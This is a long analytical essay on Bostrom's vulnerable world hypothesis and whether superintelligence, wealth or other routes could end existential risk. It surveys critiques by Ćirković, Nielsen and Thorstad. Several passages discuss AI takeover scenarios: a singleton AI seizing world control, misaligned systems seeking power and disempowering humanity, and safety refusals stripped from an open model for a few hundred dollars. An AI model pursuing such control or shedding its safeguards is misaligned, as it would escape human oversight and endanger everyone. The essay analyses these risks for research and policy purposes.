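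The broader principle is *differential technological development*, which means slowing down dangerous technologies, especially those that raise existential risk, and speeding up protective ones. It can work even if people will eventually invent everything that can be invented, because the order in which they invent things still matters. A vaccine that arrives before an engineered virus is much more useful than one that arrives ten years after it. Bostrom's suggestions include monitoring disease outbreaks, detecting secret weapons programs and refusing to work on bioweapons.

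The principle requires some ability to predict which inventions will be dangerous. In the simplest version of the urn, nobody can predict a ball's color before drawing it, so Bostrom adds textures that hint at the colors. The more serious limitation is that delaying a dangerous invention helps only if protection eventually arrives. For some dangers, protection may be much harder to develop than the weapon, or attackers may keep the advantage even after technology has advanced nearly as far as it can.

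Changing people's motives would do little against Type-1 vulnerabilities. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce the risk from these vulnerabilities by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows how destructive a future black ball would be. If each attacker could kill a million people, killing 15 percent of humanity would take about 1,200 attackers, but if each could kill a billion, two would be enough. Halving the residual prevents devastation only when the number of attackers required lies between the residual's old size and its new one.

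He treats each order of magnitude of destructive power as roughly equally likely. A factor of two covers about 0.3 of an order of magnitude. If the number of attackers required could lie anywhere within a range of four orders of magnitude, the chance that it falls in this factor-of-two gap is 0.3 divided by 4, or about 8 percent. A range of three orders gives 10 percent, and a range of six gives 5 percent. Even a 90 percent cut in the residual, which is one order of magnitude, would remove only a quarter of the risk if the range is four orders.

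The estimate assumes that the range is this wide and that every part of it is equally likely. It would be too low if most plausible weapons required slightly fewer attackers than the residual now contains. But it explains why psychiatry, education and efforts against extremism might prevent many ordinary attacks and still leave most of the danger from a black ball.

Better motives could help more with other vulnerabilities. Bostrom thinks the ability to launch a safe first strike would be much less alarming between countries that regarded each other as Finland and Sweden do, and only a few governments would have to change their motives. When a dangerous technique is new and only specialists can use it, screening laboratory staff could also delay its misuse by several years.

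Type-2b vulnerabilities are harder to deal with this way because they involve so many people. Suppose an action saves each person a fraction of a year's income but devastates civilization if half of humanity takes it. A saving of less than 1 percent might tempt that many people. If everyone became altruistic enough to resist until the saving reached 2 percent instead of 1 percent, this would prevent disaster only if the saving fell between those figures.

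Bostrom also considers several narrower controls. Secrecy fails when other scientists can make the same discovery. Restricting materials works for plutonium but not for glass and batteries. The threat of punishment does not stop people willing to die. Caution by one laboratory or government achieves little if others carry on, and risk assessments are useful only if somebody acts on them.

### What would remain after these remedies fail

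Bostrom concludes that a general ability to withstand black balls would require extremely effective policing within countries and strong governance between them. He thinks the two together would "stabilize most vulnerabilities", even if the hypothesis is true. His surveillance scheme uses AI only to analyze recordings and flag suspicious behavior for human officers, and his remedy does not include superintelligence.

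Policing and greater cooperation alone would not prevent a Type-0 disaster, because by definition decision-makers would have gone ahead even if they had cooperated. A defender with much better scientific judgment might notice the danger they missed, which is one reason to want something more capable than a world government. But better physics or a habit of testing risky ideas slowly might also reveal it.

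The danger can also end by means other than policing and governance. Bostrom describes vulnerabilities as opening and closing. The easy-bomb vulnerability opens when someone discovers the method, and it closes when affordable technology can prevent nuclear explosions from causing unacceptable damage, or when people lose the ability to make the bombs. The world is permanently vulnerable only if neither ever happens. Until the vulnerability closes, policing and governance can stabilize the world by preventing the catastrophe.

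The hypothesis gives a reason to doubt that risk will fall by itself while society stays as it is, which supports part of the case for superintelligent defense. But it weakens the claim that only superintelligence could help. Anyone who makes that claim must also show that some existential vulnerability would never close and that human police and governments could not contain it.

The argument by elimination does not settle this, because it is about protection against the whole range of possible black balls, and a civilization has to survive only the ones it draws. Background checks, disease monitoring and safer laboratories might be enough for those, although nobody could be sure in advance. Bostrom suggests that it might be prudent to start with such partial measures in the fields where black balls seem most likely, but warns that the protection might be temporary.

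### Is invention really a lottery?

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković objects that the urn makes invention look random. He asks why society should wait for dangerous technologies to appear before regulating them. He proposes a map of possible technologies, like the "tech trees" in strategy games, which show the earlier inventions each new one requires. Researchers could use it to find the black balls in advance and leave them in the urn. He compares the task to repairing a car, which looks hopeless to most drivers but is routine for a mechanic who understands how groups of parts work together.

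The comparison with mechanics offers limited reassurance, because mechanics learn from thousands of cars that have already broken down. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that many major challenges and new concepts were nowhere near foreseeable, even to people who tried hard to predict them. Ćirković answers that experts have often declared things impossible shortly before somebody did them, and he puts the burden of proof on skeptics. That is a fair reply to the claim that mapping can never work, but it is not evidence that a map would be complete. Even a good map could show attackers where to look, and every country would have to obey its warnings, which again requires global governance. A map would be most useful for deciding which protective technologies to develop first. Ćirković presents his proposals as additions to Bostrom's framework rather than a refutation.

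Nielsen also questions whether the balls in the urn have fixed colors, because a technology's danger depends on everything around it. A virus that would kill billions of people in one population might be harmless in another whose immune systems already recognize it. Fire is much less dangerous in a city with fire-resistant buildings, firefighters and building codes. On this view, whether a deadly invention exists matters less than whether civilization will at some point have it without protection. This makes differential technological development more promising, since protective inventions can reduce the danger of a technology before anyone invents it.

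Nielsen thinks that science nobody yet understands may contain "recipes for ruin", meaning cheap and simple instructions for immense destruction. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each covered by a thin protective layer. Its inhabitants would never have seen fire. But once they learned enough chemistry, one of them could use a little oxygen and an intense spark to start a blaze that spread across the planet. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry, but the example still undermines the idea that great destruction must require great resources, because almost all the energy would come from the sand rather than the attacker.

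### How many people would want to do it?

A forum post titled *on the vulnerable world hypothesis* argues that people who might cause a global catastrophe have different motives. Many terrorists use violence to achieve some other goal, so governments can negotiate with them. People who want destruction for its own sake are much rarer, so they probably have fewer connections and less skill. The post also observes that such a catastrophe has not happened, even though some people want to do terrible things and the means seem to exist. Either causing one is harder than it looks, or the people who want to are less competent than feared, or existing precautions work better than expected.

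These points are stronger evidence against high estimates of today's risk than against the hypothesis itself, which concerns future technologies that might need much less skill. Al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both sought nuclear and biological weapons, so some organized groups have had the motive. No such group is known to have obtained a nuclear weapon, which is unsurprising because the materials are so hard to make.

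Ćirković adds that the size of the apocalyptic residual can change. He suggests that totalitarian government creates apocalyptic attackers, an effect he names after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. After Red Guards kill her father, she comes to despise humanity and invites aliens to invade the Earth. Heavy policing meant to stop apocalyptic attackers might therefore create some of them.

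A novel cannot show how common this is, and he offers no measurements. If Bostrom is roughly right that halving the residual would change the risk only modestly, then doubling it would also have a modest effect. That effect would still matter if policing failed to stop the attackers it had created.

### Would faster progress be safer?

Some defenders of free societies and rapid innovation accept that black balls may exist but draw the opposite conclusion about policy. They suppose that every dangerous technology has an antidote, such as a vaccine for a virus, and that a civilization with all possible technologies would be safe. On this view, the danger is getting the weapon before the antidote. If many people explore in different directions, they may find both at once, and faster research shortens the wait for the antidote.

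Even on the argument's own assumptions, exploring in many directions helps only a little. Suppose that 1,000 technologies remain, including one weapon and its antidote, and that they arrive in random order. If they arrive one at a time, the weapon has a 50 percent chance of coming first. If they arrive ten at a time, that chance falls only to about 49.5 percent.

If a weapon creates the same hazard every year until its antidote arrives, doubling the pace of invention halves the wait and therefore the total hazard. But an antidote has to be in use before it can protect anyone, and faster research may not speed up factories, clinical trials or distribution. Defenders also have to maintain protection everywhere against attackers who may need to succeed only once, though far more people want to prevent a catastrophe than to cause one. Faster invention does not help against a Type-0 accident that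 destroys everything at once.

The same defenders doubt that governments can steer technology well. A ban on laser enrichment would stop law-abiding companies that make reactor fuel, but perhaps not a government that wanted a bomb, so the most dangerous users could make up a larger share of those who remain. This is a good reason to prefer funding protective technologies over banning dangerous ones where both are possible, but a weaker reason to leave the matter to the market. Nielsen points out that markets undersupply many kinds of safety, because everyone benefits from the protection but only the buyer pays for it. He suggests taxes on harmful technologies and new ways of financing public goods.

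### Does the hypothesis justify mass surveillance?

Critics often attack the paper as a plea for a global police state. One objection is that vaccines, protective equipment or stronger immune systems could deal with an engineered pandemic without surveillance. Another is that an all-powerful world government might cause the devastation it was meant to prevent.

Bostrom's case for surveillance is conditional. He sees a reason to develop greater powers of policing and governance, because they would protect against many vulnerabilities, but he thinks its weight depends on how likely the hypothesis is. If the hypothesis were half as likely, the reason would be about half as strong. He offers no overall verdict, and he acknowledges that such powers could help tyrants and leave the world with a single point of failure. But he also holds the strong view that a *general* defense against technologies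 that put mass destruction within any individual's reach would require constant worldwide surveillance.

His defenders can reply to the point about vaccines that a technology counts as a Type-1 vulnerability only if it makes devastation extremely likely in the world as it is, with whatever vaccines and equipment it has. If those are good enough, there is no vulnerability that needs policing. This reply saves the argument, but it makes the need for surveillance depend on whether protection can keep up with attack, which is a factual question about each technology that the definition cannot settle.

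### What evidence could count against it

Nielsen observes that nobody can test the hypothesis in the usual way, because it concerns all possible future technologies, most of them not yet imagined. A safe century would not refute it, because the black ball might come in the next one. A catastrophe would not prove it, because it might not have been nearly inevitable. He contrasts the hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", the view that civilization is extremely unlikely to reach a point where its destruction becomes nearly inevitable, even without stronger policing and governance. Many positions lie between the two, and evidence can make some of them more plausible than others.

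The long record of safe inventions is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose that people have made 500 million inventions and discoveries without drawing a black ball. At 95 percent confidence, that record rules out only risks above about 1 in 170 million per invention. At that risk, another 500 million inventions would have a 95 percent chance of including a black ball. The calculation also assumes that future inventions will be no more dangerous than past ones, but they may be more dangerous.

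Trends in destructive power would be more informative. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, a post about an early version of the paper, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubted the common belief that small groups can do more and more damage with weapons, germs or computers. He had yet to see a data series showing such a trend for any of these harms. Type-1 vulnerabilities would look less likely if the cost of killing a million people stayed high for decades while science advanced, and more likely if that cost fell steadily. Neither trend would be much evidence about the other three types, or about a sudden discovery like the easy bomb.

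People who focus on weapons can also miss dangers that have no attacker. *Fragile world hypothesis/polycrises* describes the "fragile world hypothesis", which is that continued technological development will make civilization so fragile that a shock big enough to cause complete collapse becomes almost certain. Evidence that power grids, food supplies and financial systems are getting better at recovering from shocks would count against this hypothesis. It would also weaken Bostrom's hypothesis, since a more resilient society can absorb an attack that would devastate a fragile one.

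The most relevant evidence on superintelligent defense is how vulnerabilities have been closed. For each dangerous technology, researchers can ask how long affordable protection took to arrive, how much it cost compared with an attack, and whether it kept working as attackers adapted. If protection usually arrived in time and lasted, there would be less reason to believe that the hazard rate has a permanent floor. This record could not rule out an exception, though, and a single technology that remained easy to use and impossible to defend against would make the hypothesis true.

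## What a superintelligence could protect against, and for how long

A superintelligence could protect civilization in four main ways. It could invent defenses before anyone used the weapons they counter, detect and stop attacks, help countries check that others were keeping their agreements, or govern the world. All four depend on things that intelligence alone does not supply, such as factories, data and authority. AI well short of superintelligence could do some of this work.

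### Inventing defenses before threats arrive

A vulnerability closes when people have an affordable way to prevent unacceptable damage, so a system that did research faster than all human laboratories together might close many vulnerabilities early. Invention could help with all four of Bostrom's types of vulnerability. Vaccines would limit the harm from a pathogen that a small group released (Type-1), and submarines that nobody could track would remove the advantage of a nuclear first strike (Type-2a). Cheap clean energy would remove much of the temptation to burn fuels that overheat the planet (Type-2b). Better physics might show that an experiment was unsafe before anyone ran it (Type-0).

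But a design protects nobody until people test, manufacture and distribute the product. Thorstad (2024) points out in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that if engineers make nine-tenths of a computation instantaneous but cannot speed up the rest, the whole computation runs only ten times faster. The same reasoning applies to vaccines. Suppose a vaccine takes one month to design and nine months to test, manufacture and distribute. Instant design would save one month, and a virus that spread like measles would circle the world in the other nine. A superintelligence might speed up the later steps too, for example by having factories built in advance, but any step that stayed slow would still limit how soon people were protected.

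Defense may also cost far more than attack. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) gives the example of fire, which one person can start for nothing. Americans spent about $273 billion on fire protection in 2014 and still lost $55 billion to fire, together about 1.9 percent of the country's output. A rich society can afford that, but a hazard fifty times as expensive would consume almost all of its output.

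Some dangers may have no complete remedy. *Charting the Precipice*, which Bernard wrote for the think tank Rethink Priorities, suggests that AI might predict supervolcanic eruptions and solar flares or soften their effects, but not prevent them. Wars between great powers may be even harder to protect against, especially if AI speeds up arms races. The natural disasters matter less because their yearly existential risk is already tiny.

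Narrow AI can do much of this inventing. Nielsen notes that AlphaFold and similar systems surpassed the best human scientists at designing proteins by training on public data, and that AlphaChip lays out computer chips in hours instead of weeks or months. None of these systems is superhuman at anything else. Such tools can't detect dangers outside their own field, so people still have to decide what needs a defense. A general superintelligence would therefore help most against threats that nobody had thought of.

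### Detecting and stopping attacks

To stop an attack, a defender needs sensors or records that reveal it, legal authority to intervene, and officers or machines that can arrive in time. A more intelligent defender can draw more conclusions from the same data, but it cannot see into a basement without a sensor. This kind of protection works best against Type-1 attackers and governments secretly preparing a first strike. It does little about Type-2b harms, which people cause openly and often legally, and nothing about a Type-0 accident caused by activity that the police have no reason to consider dangerous.

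How reliable the defender must be depends on the weapon. Suppose that each of the 8,000 or so people in Bostrom's apocalyptic residual makes one attack. If the weapon is an easily made nuclear bomb and devastation takes hundreds of explosions, police who stop 99 percent of attacks let through about 80, and civilization survives. But if one release of a pathogen is enough, police who stop 99 percent will almost certainly fail to prevent devastation. Even at 99.99 percent, there is a 55 percent chance that at least one attacker succeeds, and at 99.9999 percent the chance falls to 0.8 percent.

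No human police force comes close to that, which is the best reason to want a superintelligence for this job. But a defender can make the job easier by watching the few steps that every attacker must take. Nielsen lists such measures as part of the best skeptical reply to his own fears: controls on equipment that synthesizes biological material, screening of orders for viral sequences, and ordinary law enforcement and intelligence work. Today's software can screen an order, and Bostrom's surveillance scheme does not need superintelligence either. These methods fail when the ingredients are as common as glass and batteries.

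A superintelligence's ability to protect people would also be limited by its authority. Rethink Priorities points out that if technology comes to favor attackers, safety would depend on AI stopping people from using the weapons, and the necessary monitoring might be politically impossible. A more capable system might need less monitoring, but it would still need permission from others to do it.

### Making agreements verifiable

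In many Type-2a cases, each government would prefer that nobody attack or race ahead, but cannot tell whether its rivals are cheating. Reliable verification would remove that reason to strike first. It could also support agreements on Type-2b harms such as emissions. It would not directly stop individual attackers, because they are not parties to treaties, though it might lead governments to police them.

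Verification needs access to sites, an inspector whom all sides trust, and a penalty that makes cheating unprofitable. Access is difficult because even honest countries have secrets. For example, a navy that proved how many missiles its submarines carried might reveal where the submarines hide. Unlike a human inspector, who would remember what he saw, an AI inspector could examine everything, report only whether the country had kept to the limit, and then be erased.

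Such an inspector would need to be trustworthy more than highly intelligent. Each side would have to be sure that the other had not hidden instructions in the inspector's software or tampered with its hardware, and a simple system is easier to check than a superintelligence. A government would have particular reason to distrust a superintelligent inspector built by its rival. Superintelligence would be more useful for finding concealed weapons from faint, indirect evidence, or for devising terms that both sides would prefer over conflict.

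Verification fails when a country can benefit from cheating even after it is caught. If a country can turn a violation into a decisive weapon within weeks, its rivals may discover the violation too late to respond. Someone must then have the power to stop the violator immediately, and an inspector with that power would have some of the authority of a government.

### Governing as a singleton

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes how one AI project might come to control the world, forming what he calls a "singleton". Its AI improves itself so quickly that the project gains a decisive advantage over every competitor. The AI acquires "cognitive superpowers" that allow it to take control. It might then rule directly, or a person, company or state might rule with its help. Either ruler could suppress dangerous technologies, perhaps beginning with a pivotal act that stopped anyone else from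 building a hostile AI.

A singleton would deal with Type-2 vulnerabilities especially well because it would have no rival to fear and could forbid or tax the small harms that add up to a large one. It could also stop Type-1 attackers if it policed individuals closely. It would help against Type-0 accidents only if its scientific judgment was better than everyone else's, because there would be no other decision-maker to refuse a mistaken experiment.

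A human world government could also be a singleton, but superintelligence adds a way to take control without every country's consent. Governments that saw this coming would have a strong reason to sabotage the project or race against it, so trying to end Type-2a vulnerabilities could create a severe one.

The singleton argument relies heavily on a claim about how fast AI can improve, because one project's chance of pulling so far ahead depends on that speed. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes that self-improving AI would widen the gap between the leader and a rival a few months behind. A rival six months behind is about 70 percent as capable as the leader if capability doubles every year, but less than 2 percent as capable if it doubles every month.

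### Thorstad and the singularity hypothesis

Thorstad sets aside the AI route in a footnote to *High risk, low reward*, saying that the argument raises conceptual and empirical questions too difficult to settle in one paper. He neither accepts nor rejects the argument there, so the paper, including its criticisms of other exits, is not evidence for or against the claim that AI would succeed.

In an October 2025 interview, Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, Thorstad described people who expect AI to become so capable that risk drops by four or five orders of magnitude and stays there for about a billion years. He argued that they need to explain where such powers would come from, and that in the most popular version of the argument they come from a singularity.

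Thorstad defines the singularity hypothesis as the claim that self-improving AI will grow in general intelligence at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Its advocates usually mean hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity in a finite time. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 and becomes infinite at 18.

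In Bostrom's model, a system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort that goes into improving it (its "optimization power") divided by the difficulty of improving it (its "recalcitrance"). If the system does its own research, effort is proportional to its intelligence, *I*. If the difficulty stays constant, *I* then grows at a rate proportional to *I*, which is exponential growth. If each improvement makes the next one easier, so that the difficulty falls as 1/*I*, the rate is proportional to *I*², and growth is hyperbolic.

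Thorstad thinks the difficulty will rise instead. Researchers find the easy ideas first, so later ones take more work. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of pharmaceutical research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than 40 drugs that American regulators approved, and in the 2000s it produced less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, engineers doubled the number of transistors on a chip every two years, but their research productivity fell eighteenfold. A single bottleneck can also hold back a whole process, and physical limits eventually halt any rapid growth. Thorstad cites a 1960 model that extrapolated hyperbolic population growth and predicted an infinite population by 2026.

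He adds that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential increases in computing power have brought roughly linear improvements in performance.

Progress can accelerate even if new ideas become harder to find. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reviews a model in which λ measures how strongly extra research effort speeds up progress and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. In the usual form of this model, if software does its own research and the effort grows in step with the software's quality *A*, the percentage growth rate is proportional to *A*^(λ − β), so growth accelerates when λ exceeds β. The most detailed study of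 software research to date, by Erdil and colleagues in 2024, found that returns may be high enough for hyperbolic growth, but the evidence was not conclusive.

The model assumes that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research. A commenter on *rebooting the singularity*, a forum post introducing a reply to Thorstad by Tom Davidson and a co-author, doubted this because identical copies would have the same blind spots. The co-author gave the example of duplicating a talented engineer named Ava. Her copies would bring no new training, but they could retrain and work on different problems, whereas a company that kept hiring would have to settle for less able people. The commenter agreed that the first few copies would help about as much as new colleagues, but expected a company made up only of Avas to suffer from groupthink.

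*rebooting the singularity* also separates a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one. Its abstract describes the weak version as nearly as worrying for AI safety and much easier to defend. In the Into AI Safety interview, Thorstad called the weak version a different claim that needs its own discussion, since it drops both accelerating growth and enormous superiority over humans. The abstract of *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a talk on these criticisms, takes the middle view that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable but self-improvement could credibly bring important changes within a short time.

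There is already some evidence of the feedback loop behind the hypothesis. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, points out that Anthropic and OpenAI have said that they plan to use their models to develop the next ones. AI also already writes most of the leading laboratories' code. This does not establish that growth will be hyperbolic, because the parts of research that AI has not sped up could still act as bottlenecks, and later improvements may take more work than earlier ones.

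The speed of progress matters less for protection than the interview suggests. A system that took fifty years to become superintelligent could still invent vaccines, detect attacks and inspect missile sites. Thorstad's arguments most weaken the idea of a singleton that seizes control, since slower progress gives competitors time to catch up, as Bostrom acknowledges. They also weaken the best-known argument that AI will destroy humanity, which also depends on rapid growth. Anyone persuaded by Thorstad should therefore expect AI to provide less protection and pose less danger in the near future.

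### A chain of premises

Even if AI becomes superintelligent, several other conditions must hold for it to end the time of perils. Rethink Priorities lists 18 premises that someone might need in order to argue that aligned AI will end it and that reducing existential risk is therefore overwhelmingly valuable.

| Part of the argument | Premises |
|---|---|
| Existential risk is high now | 1. AI that can plan and act strategically becomes possible and affordable. 2. People have strong incentives to deploy it. 3. Aligned AI is much harder to build than misaligned AI. 4. Some misaligned systems seek power. 5. Some of these permanently disempower humanity. 6. Other risks are significant but do not end humanity first. |
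| Aligned AI lowers the risk and keeps it low | 7. It is capable enough to solve the other existential risks. 8. It also eliminates the risk from misaligned AI. 9. It stays aligned indefinitely. 10. No bad actor ever controls it. 11. No unknown danger defeats it. |
| The future is large and good | 12. Aligned AI produces a great deal of value. 13. Human lives are good. 14. Animal lives are not too bad. 15. Digital minds matter, and their lives are not too bad. 16. Humanity does not encounter aliens. |
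| Morality gives the future great weight | 17. The value of the world is the sum of the values in it. 18. Future lives count for almost as much as present ones. |

Bernard doesn't defend particular probabilities, and he warns that some premises may be unnecessary. To illustrate how uncertainty accumulates, he supposes that all 18 are necessary and independent, and that a person gives each the same credence. The first five premises concern the danger of misaligned AI, and premises 12 to 15, 17 and 18 concern the value of the future. Whether an aligned superintelligence would provide lasting protection depends mainly on premises 7 to 11, so the last column below shows the same calculation for those five alone.

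| Credence in each premise | All 18 true | Premises 7 to 11 true |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0000000015% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.0004% | 3% |
| 75% | 0.6% | 24% |
| 90% | 15% | 59% |

Bernard's figure for 18 premises at 25 percent each is a hundred times too high. A person can find every step fairly likely but think it unlikely that all of them hold. Rethink Priorities concludes that a low credence in the whole story seems reasonable, and that anyone who relies on that story alone must be comfortable acting on a probability below 1 percent.

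Multiplying the credences in each premise is misleading when the premises are positively correlated. As Bernard notes, an AI that could solve every other existential risk could probably also stop misaligned AI. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that superintelligence will be capable enough to make premises 7 to 11 each 95 percent likely, and a 50 percent chance that it will be less capable and each will be only 55 percent likely. The average credence in each premise is still 75 percent, but the chance that all five are true is 41 percent, compared with 24 percent if they were independent. Some writers use the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for the mistake of splitting a claim into many steps without raising the credence in later steps on the assumption that earlier ones are true.

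Correlation can also lower the chance that a system is both capable enough and aligned. Developers may have to give up some capability to make a system safer, so the systems most likely to stay aligned may be the least able to protect anyone. If a system has a 75 percent chance of being capable enough and a 75 percent chance of staying aligned, the chance of both is 56 percent when the two are independent. It could be as low as 50 percent if no system were both incapable and misaligned.

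Some of the premises are stricter than protection requires. A superintelligence would not need to know every danger in advance if it could respond quickly enough, and a bad actor who controlled it for a week might do no lasting harm. A low credence in the AI route is also no reason to doubt the other routes. Bernard stresses that the routes are separate possibilities, so each adds to the chance that the time of perils ends.

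### Would the protection last?

Premises 9 and 10 are the hardest to satisfy because they contain the words "indefinitely" and "ever." Suppose that after a superintelligence takes over the defense of civilization, four things each have a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing an existential catastrophe: a rival superintelligence, a small group seizing the system, a change in the system's goals, and a new technology it makes possible. The total risk is then 0.04 percent a year, half of the 0.08 percent that Clancy derives from Ord's estimates for a world without superintelligence. To match the level of natural risk, about 1 in 870,000 a year, each of the four would need to have a chance below 1 in 3.5 million.

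*Rival superintelligences.* If several superintelligences exist, the danger depends on whether attack or defense has the advantage. Suppose there are ten, each with a 1 percent chance of turning hostile over a century. If a single hostile system can destroy everyone, the chance of catastrophe is nearly 10 percent. If the loyal systems can contain the hostile ones as long as they are not outnumbered, catastrophe requires at least six failures, and the chance is about 1 in 5 billion. Both figures hold only if the systems fail independently, but systems trained in similar ways could share a flaw. Rethink Priorities cites work by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggesting that one dominant aligned AI could probably withstand misaligned challengers, but asks how much freedom people would have to give up to keep it dominant.

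*Seizure by a small group.* An AI that carries out its owner's wishes protects people only from dangers the owner wants to prevent. Rethink Priorities considers owners who are terrorists or who would use the AI to increase their own share of the world's wealth, but also well-meaning owners with limited ambitions. A government that kept everyone safe and comfortable but never let civilization expand beyond Earth might, by some standards, waste most of humanity's potential, which would count as an existential catastrophe even though nobody died.

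Some evidence suggests that people can keep a powerful institution under control. Nielsen observes that the United States has never had a military coup, despite its enormously powerful armed forces, and suggests studying why. But 250 years without a coup are still consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with a risk of up to about 1.2 percent a year. A coup that seized control of a superintelligent guardian might also be harder to reverse than an ordinary one, since the new rulers would not depend on soldiers who could change sides.

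Digital systems have an advantage over human institutions in resisting a change in goals, because engineers can copy software exactly and compare the copies. Suppose a system has three copies, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming corrupted in a year, and engineers promptly restore any copy that disagrees with the other two. The majority then fails only if two copies become corrupted at about the same time, which has a chance of at most 3 in a million a year. With five copies, the chance is about 1 in 100 million.

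Copying a system preserves its goals, including any flaws in them. The guardian would also have to learn about new technologies and eventually design its successors, and each change could shift its goals or give an enemy a chance to interfere. If engineers froze the system to prevent this, it would slowly become obsolete.

These dangers may decline over time, though. A rival is most threatening before the first superintelligence has established its defenses, and engineers might test each successor more thoroughly than the last. The case for superintelligent defense depends on the yearly risk continuing to fall, because even a small constant risk would eventually make failure almost certain.

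### Nielsen's objection

New technology may be the most serious of the four threats, because a superintelligence would create it while working as intended. Nielsen argues that the basic danger of superintelligence is the power it confers, whoever wields that power. Deep knowledge of nature can serve good or bad ends. Quantum mechanics led to much of modern medicine, materials and electronics, but it also helped lead to nuclear weapons, and nobody could have had the benefits without the danger. A superintelligence might quickly uncover cheap means of mass destruction that people would have taken centuries to find or never found.

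Developers can train a system to refuse dangerous requests, but Nielsen expects this protection to be unstable. Understanding reality is a clear goal for a system, but people disagree about which truths are too dangerous for it to reveal. Armies, intelligence agencies and some open-source groups will want systems with fewer limits, and they can reuse the methods that made the restricted systems capable. Removing the limits can also be cheap. The biologist Kevin Esvelt and his colleagues spent a few hundred dollars modifying an openly available model so that it gave far more help with pandemic agents.

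Incompetence has stopped many would-be mass murderers, and superintelligence could remove that obstacle. Aum Shinrikyo had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some with scientific training. According to one historian, police found enough sarin in its possession to kill over four million people. Its attacks killed dozens. Nielsen fears that superintelligence would greatly increase the "supply of apocalyptic competence".

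One reply is that a sufficiently capable aligned system could manage what it discovered. Its makers could instruct it not to develop technology that human institutions weren't ready for, and to prepare a defense against any danger before revealing it. Even people can show this kind of foresight, and a superintelligence should see further ahead. Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction years before anyone discovered fission. Biologists who had worked toward mirror bacteria, whose reversed molecules might keep immune systems from recognizing them, publicly abandoned the work before anyone had made such an organism.

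The reply works for one system, but that system's caution does not restrain the others, and Nielsen expects other parties to build their own superintelligences unless a single organization "rises to totalitarian dominance". The AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes answered that if a singleton does emerge, its alignment matters most. Nielsen accepts that alignment would then be important, but he still thinks that companies will supply plenty of alignment research without encouragement, because it makes their products more attractive, and that this research speeds up the arrival of superintelligence. The two disagree more about how many systems there will be and which work is most neglected than about what one aligned system could do.

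There may be a middle course between dominance and a free-for-all. Nielsen thinks the first superintelligence will probably be extremely expensive and that cheap ones will follow. Before the cheap ones arrive, a few responsible owners could use their systems to build defenses and agree on controls. In ten years they might be able to stockpile vaccines and install sensors, but in ten weeks they could do little more than design them. Rapid self-improvement would make the first systems more capable, but it might also bring the cheap ones sooner.

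He would rather strengthen institutions and defensive technology outside the AI companies, though he admits he cannot see a complete path to safety that way. He also worries that defensive work will increasingly depend on AI and so enrich the companies whose power he wants to limit. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to rely on lesser AI instead of superintelligence, because the money and research behind better protective tools may also bring superintelligence closer.

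His objection means that advocates of superintelligent defense must either accept a singleton or find a way to keep superintelligence out of reckless hands. A world that could do the latter would already have some of the policing and global governance that superintelligence was supposed to make unnecessary. It might not have enough, though, because training the first superintelligence will probably take large numbers of advanced chips, which governments can track far more easily than the ingredients of an easy bomb.

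## Whether wealth, wisdom or space settlement could lower the risk

A civilization that became safe by ordinary means would not have to choose between a singleton and a world of competing superintelligences. *High risk, low reward* examines three ways this might happen. People might grow rich enough to buy safety, become wise enough to avoid danger, or spread across so many planets that nothing could kill them all. When Riley Harris posted a summary of the paper, one reader complained that it skipped AI, which they considered the main reason people expect the danger to end. Another replied that these three arguments are the most popular in the academic literature. Thorstad finds all three unconvincing, and if he is right, the case for relying on superintelligence becomes stronger.

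### How wealth could buy safety

Some economists think pollution rises while a poor country industrializes, then falls once its people are rich enough to care more about clean air than about extra goods. They call this pattern the environmental Kuznets curve. In a 2019 solo draft of what became Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper, Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed that existential risk could follow a similar curve.

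His model divides the economy into two sectors. One produces goods for consumption, and the other produces safety, such as pollution controls, better locks on nuclear weapons and protective equipment for laboratories. The yearly hazard rate is:

*δ* × *C*^*ε* × *H*^(−*β*)

Here *C* is total consumption and *H* is the total output of the safety sector. (Earlier formulas used *H* for the cumulative hazard.) The constant *δ* sets the overall level of the hazard. A 1 percent rise in consumption raises the hazard by about *ε* percent, and a 1 percent rise in safety output lowers it by about *β* percent.

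Aschenbrenner illustrates the model with *ε* = 0.4 and *β* = 0.3. Suppose the hazard starts at 0.1 percent a year. If consumption and safety output both double, the hazard changes by a factor of 2^0.4 / 2^0.3, or 1.07, and rises to 0.107 percent. If consumption doubles while safety output triples, the factor is 2^0.4 / 3^0.3, or 0.95, and the hazard falls to 0.095 percent. The hazard falls whenever safety output grows more than *ε*/*β* times as fast as consumption, or 1.33 times in this example.

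With these numbers, an economy that always devoted the same share of its workers to safety would become steadily more dangerous. But as people grow richer, they gain less from each extra purchase and value staying alive more. Someone who consumes $20,000 a year might value an extra year of life at $80,000. On Aschenbrenner's assumptions, the same person would value it at $800,000 once four times as rich. Society therefore moves workers into the safety sector, which at first reduces consumption only slightly. If 5 percent of workers produce safety, raising their share to 10 percent cuts consumption by about 5 percent and the hazard by about 20 percent, even with no new technology.

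People in the model are selfish and impatient, but wealth alone eventually makes them cautious, even if they don't care about distant generations. In the simulation, the hazard rises for a long time and then falls exponentially, so the total risk over all future years is finite.

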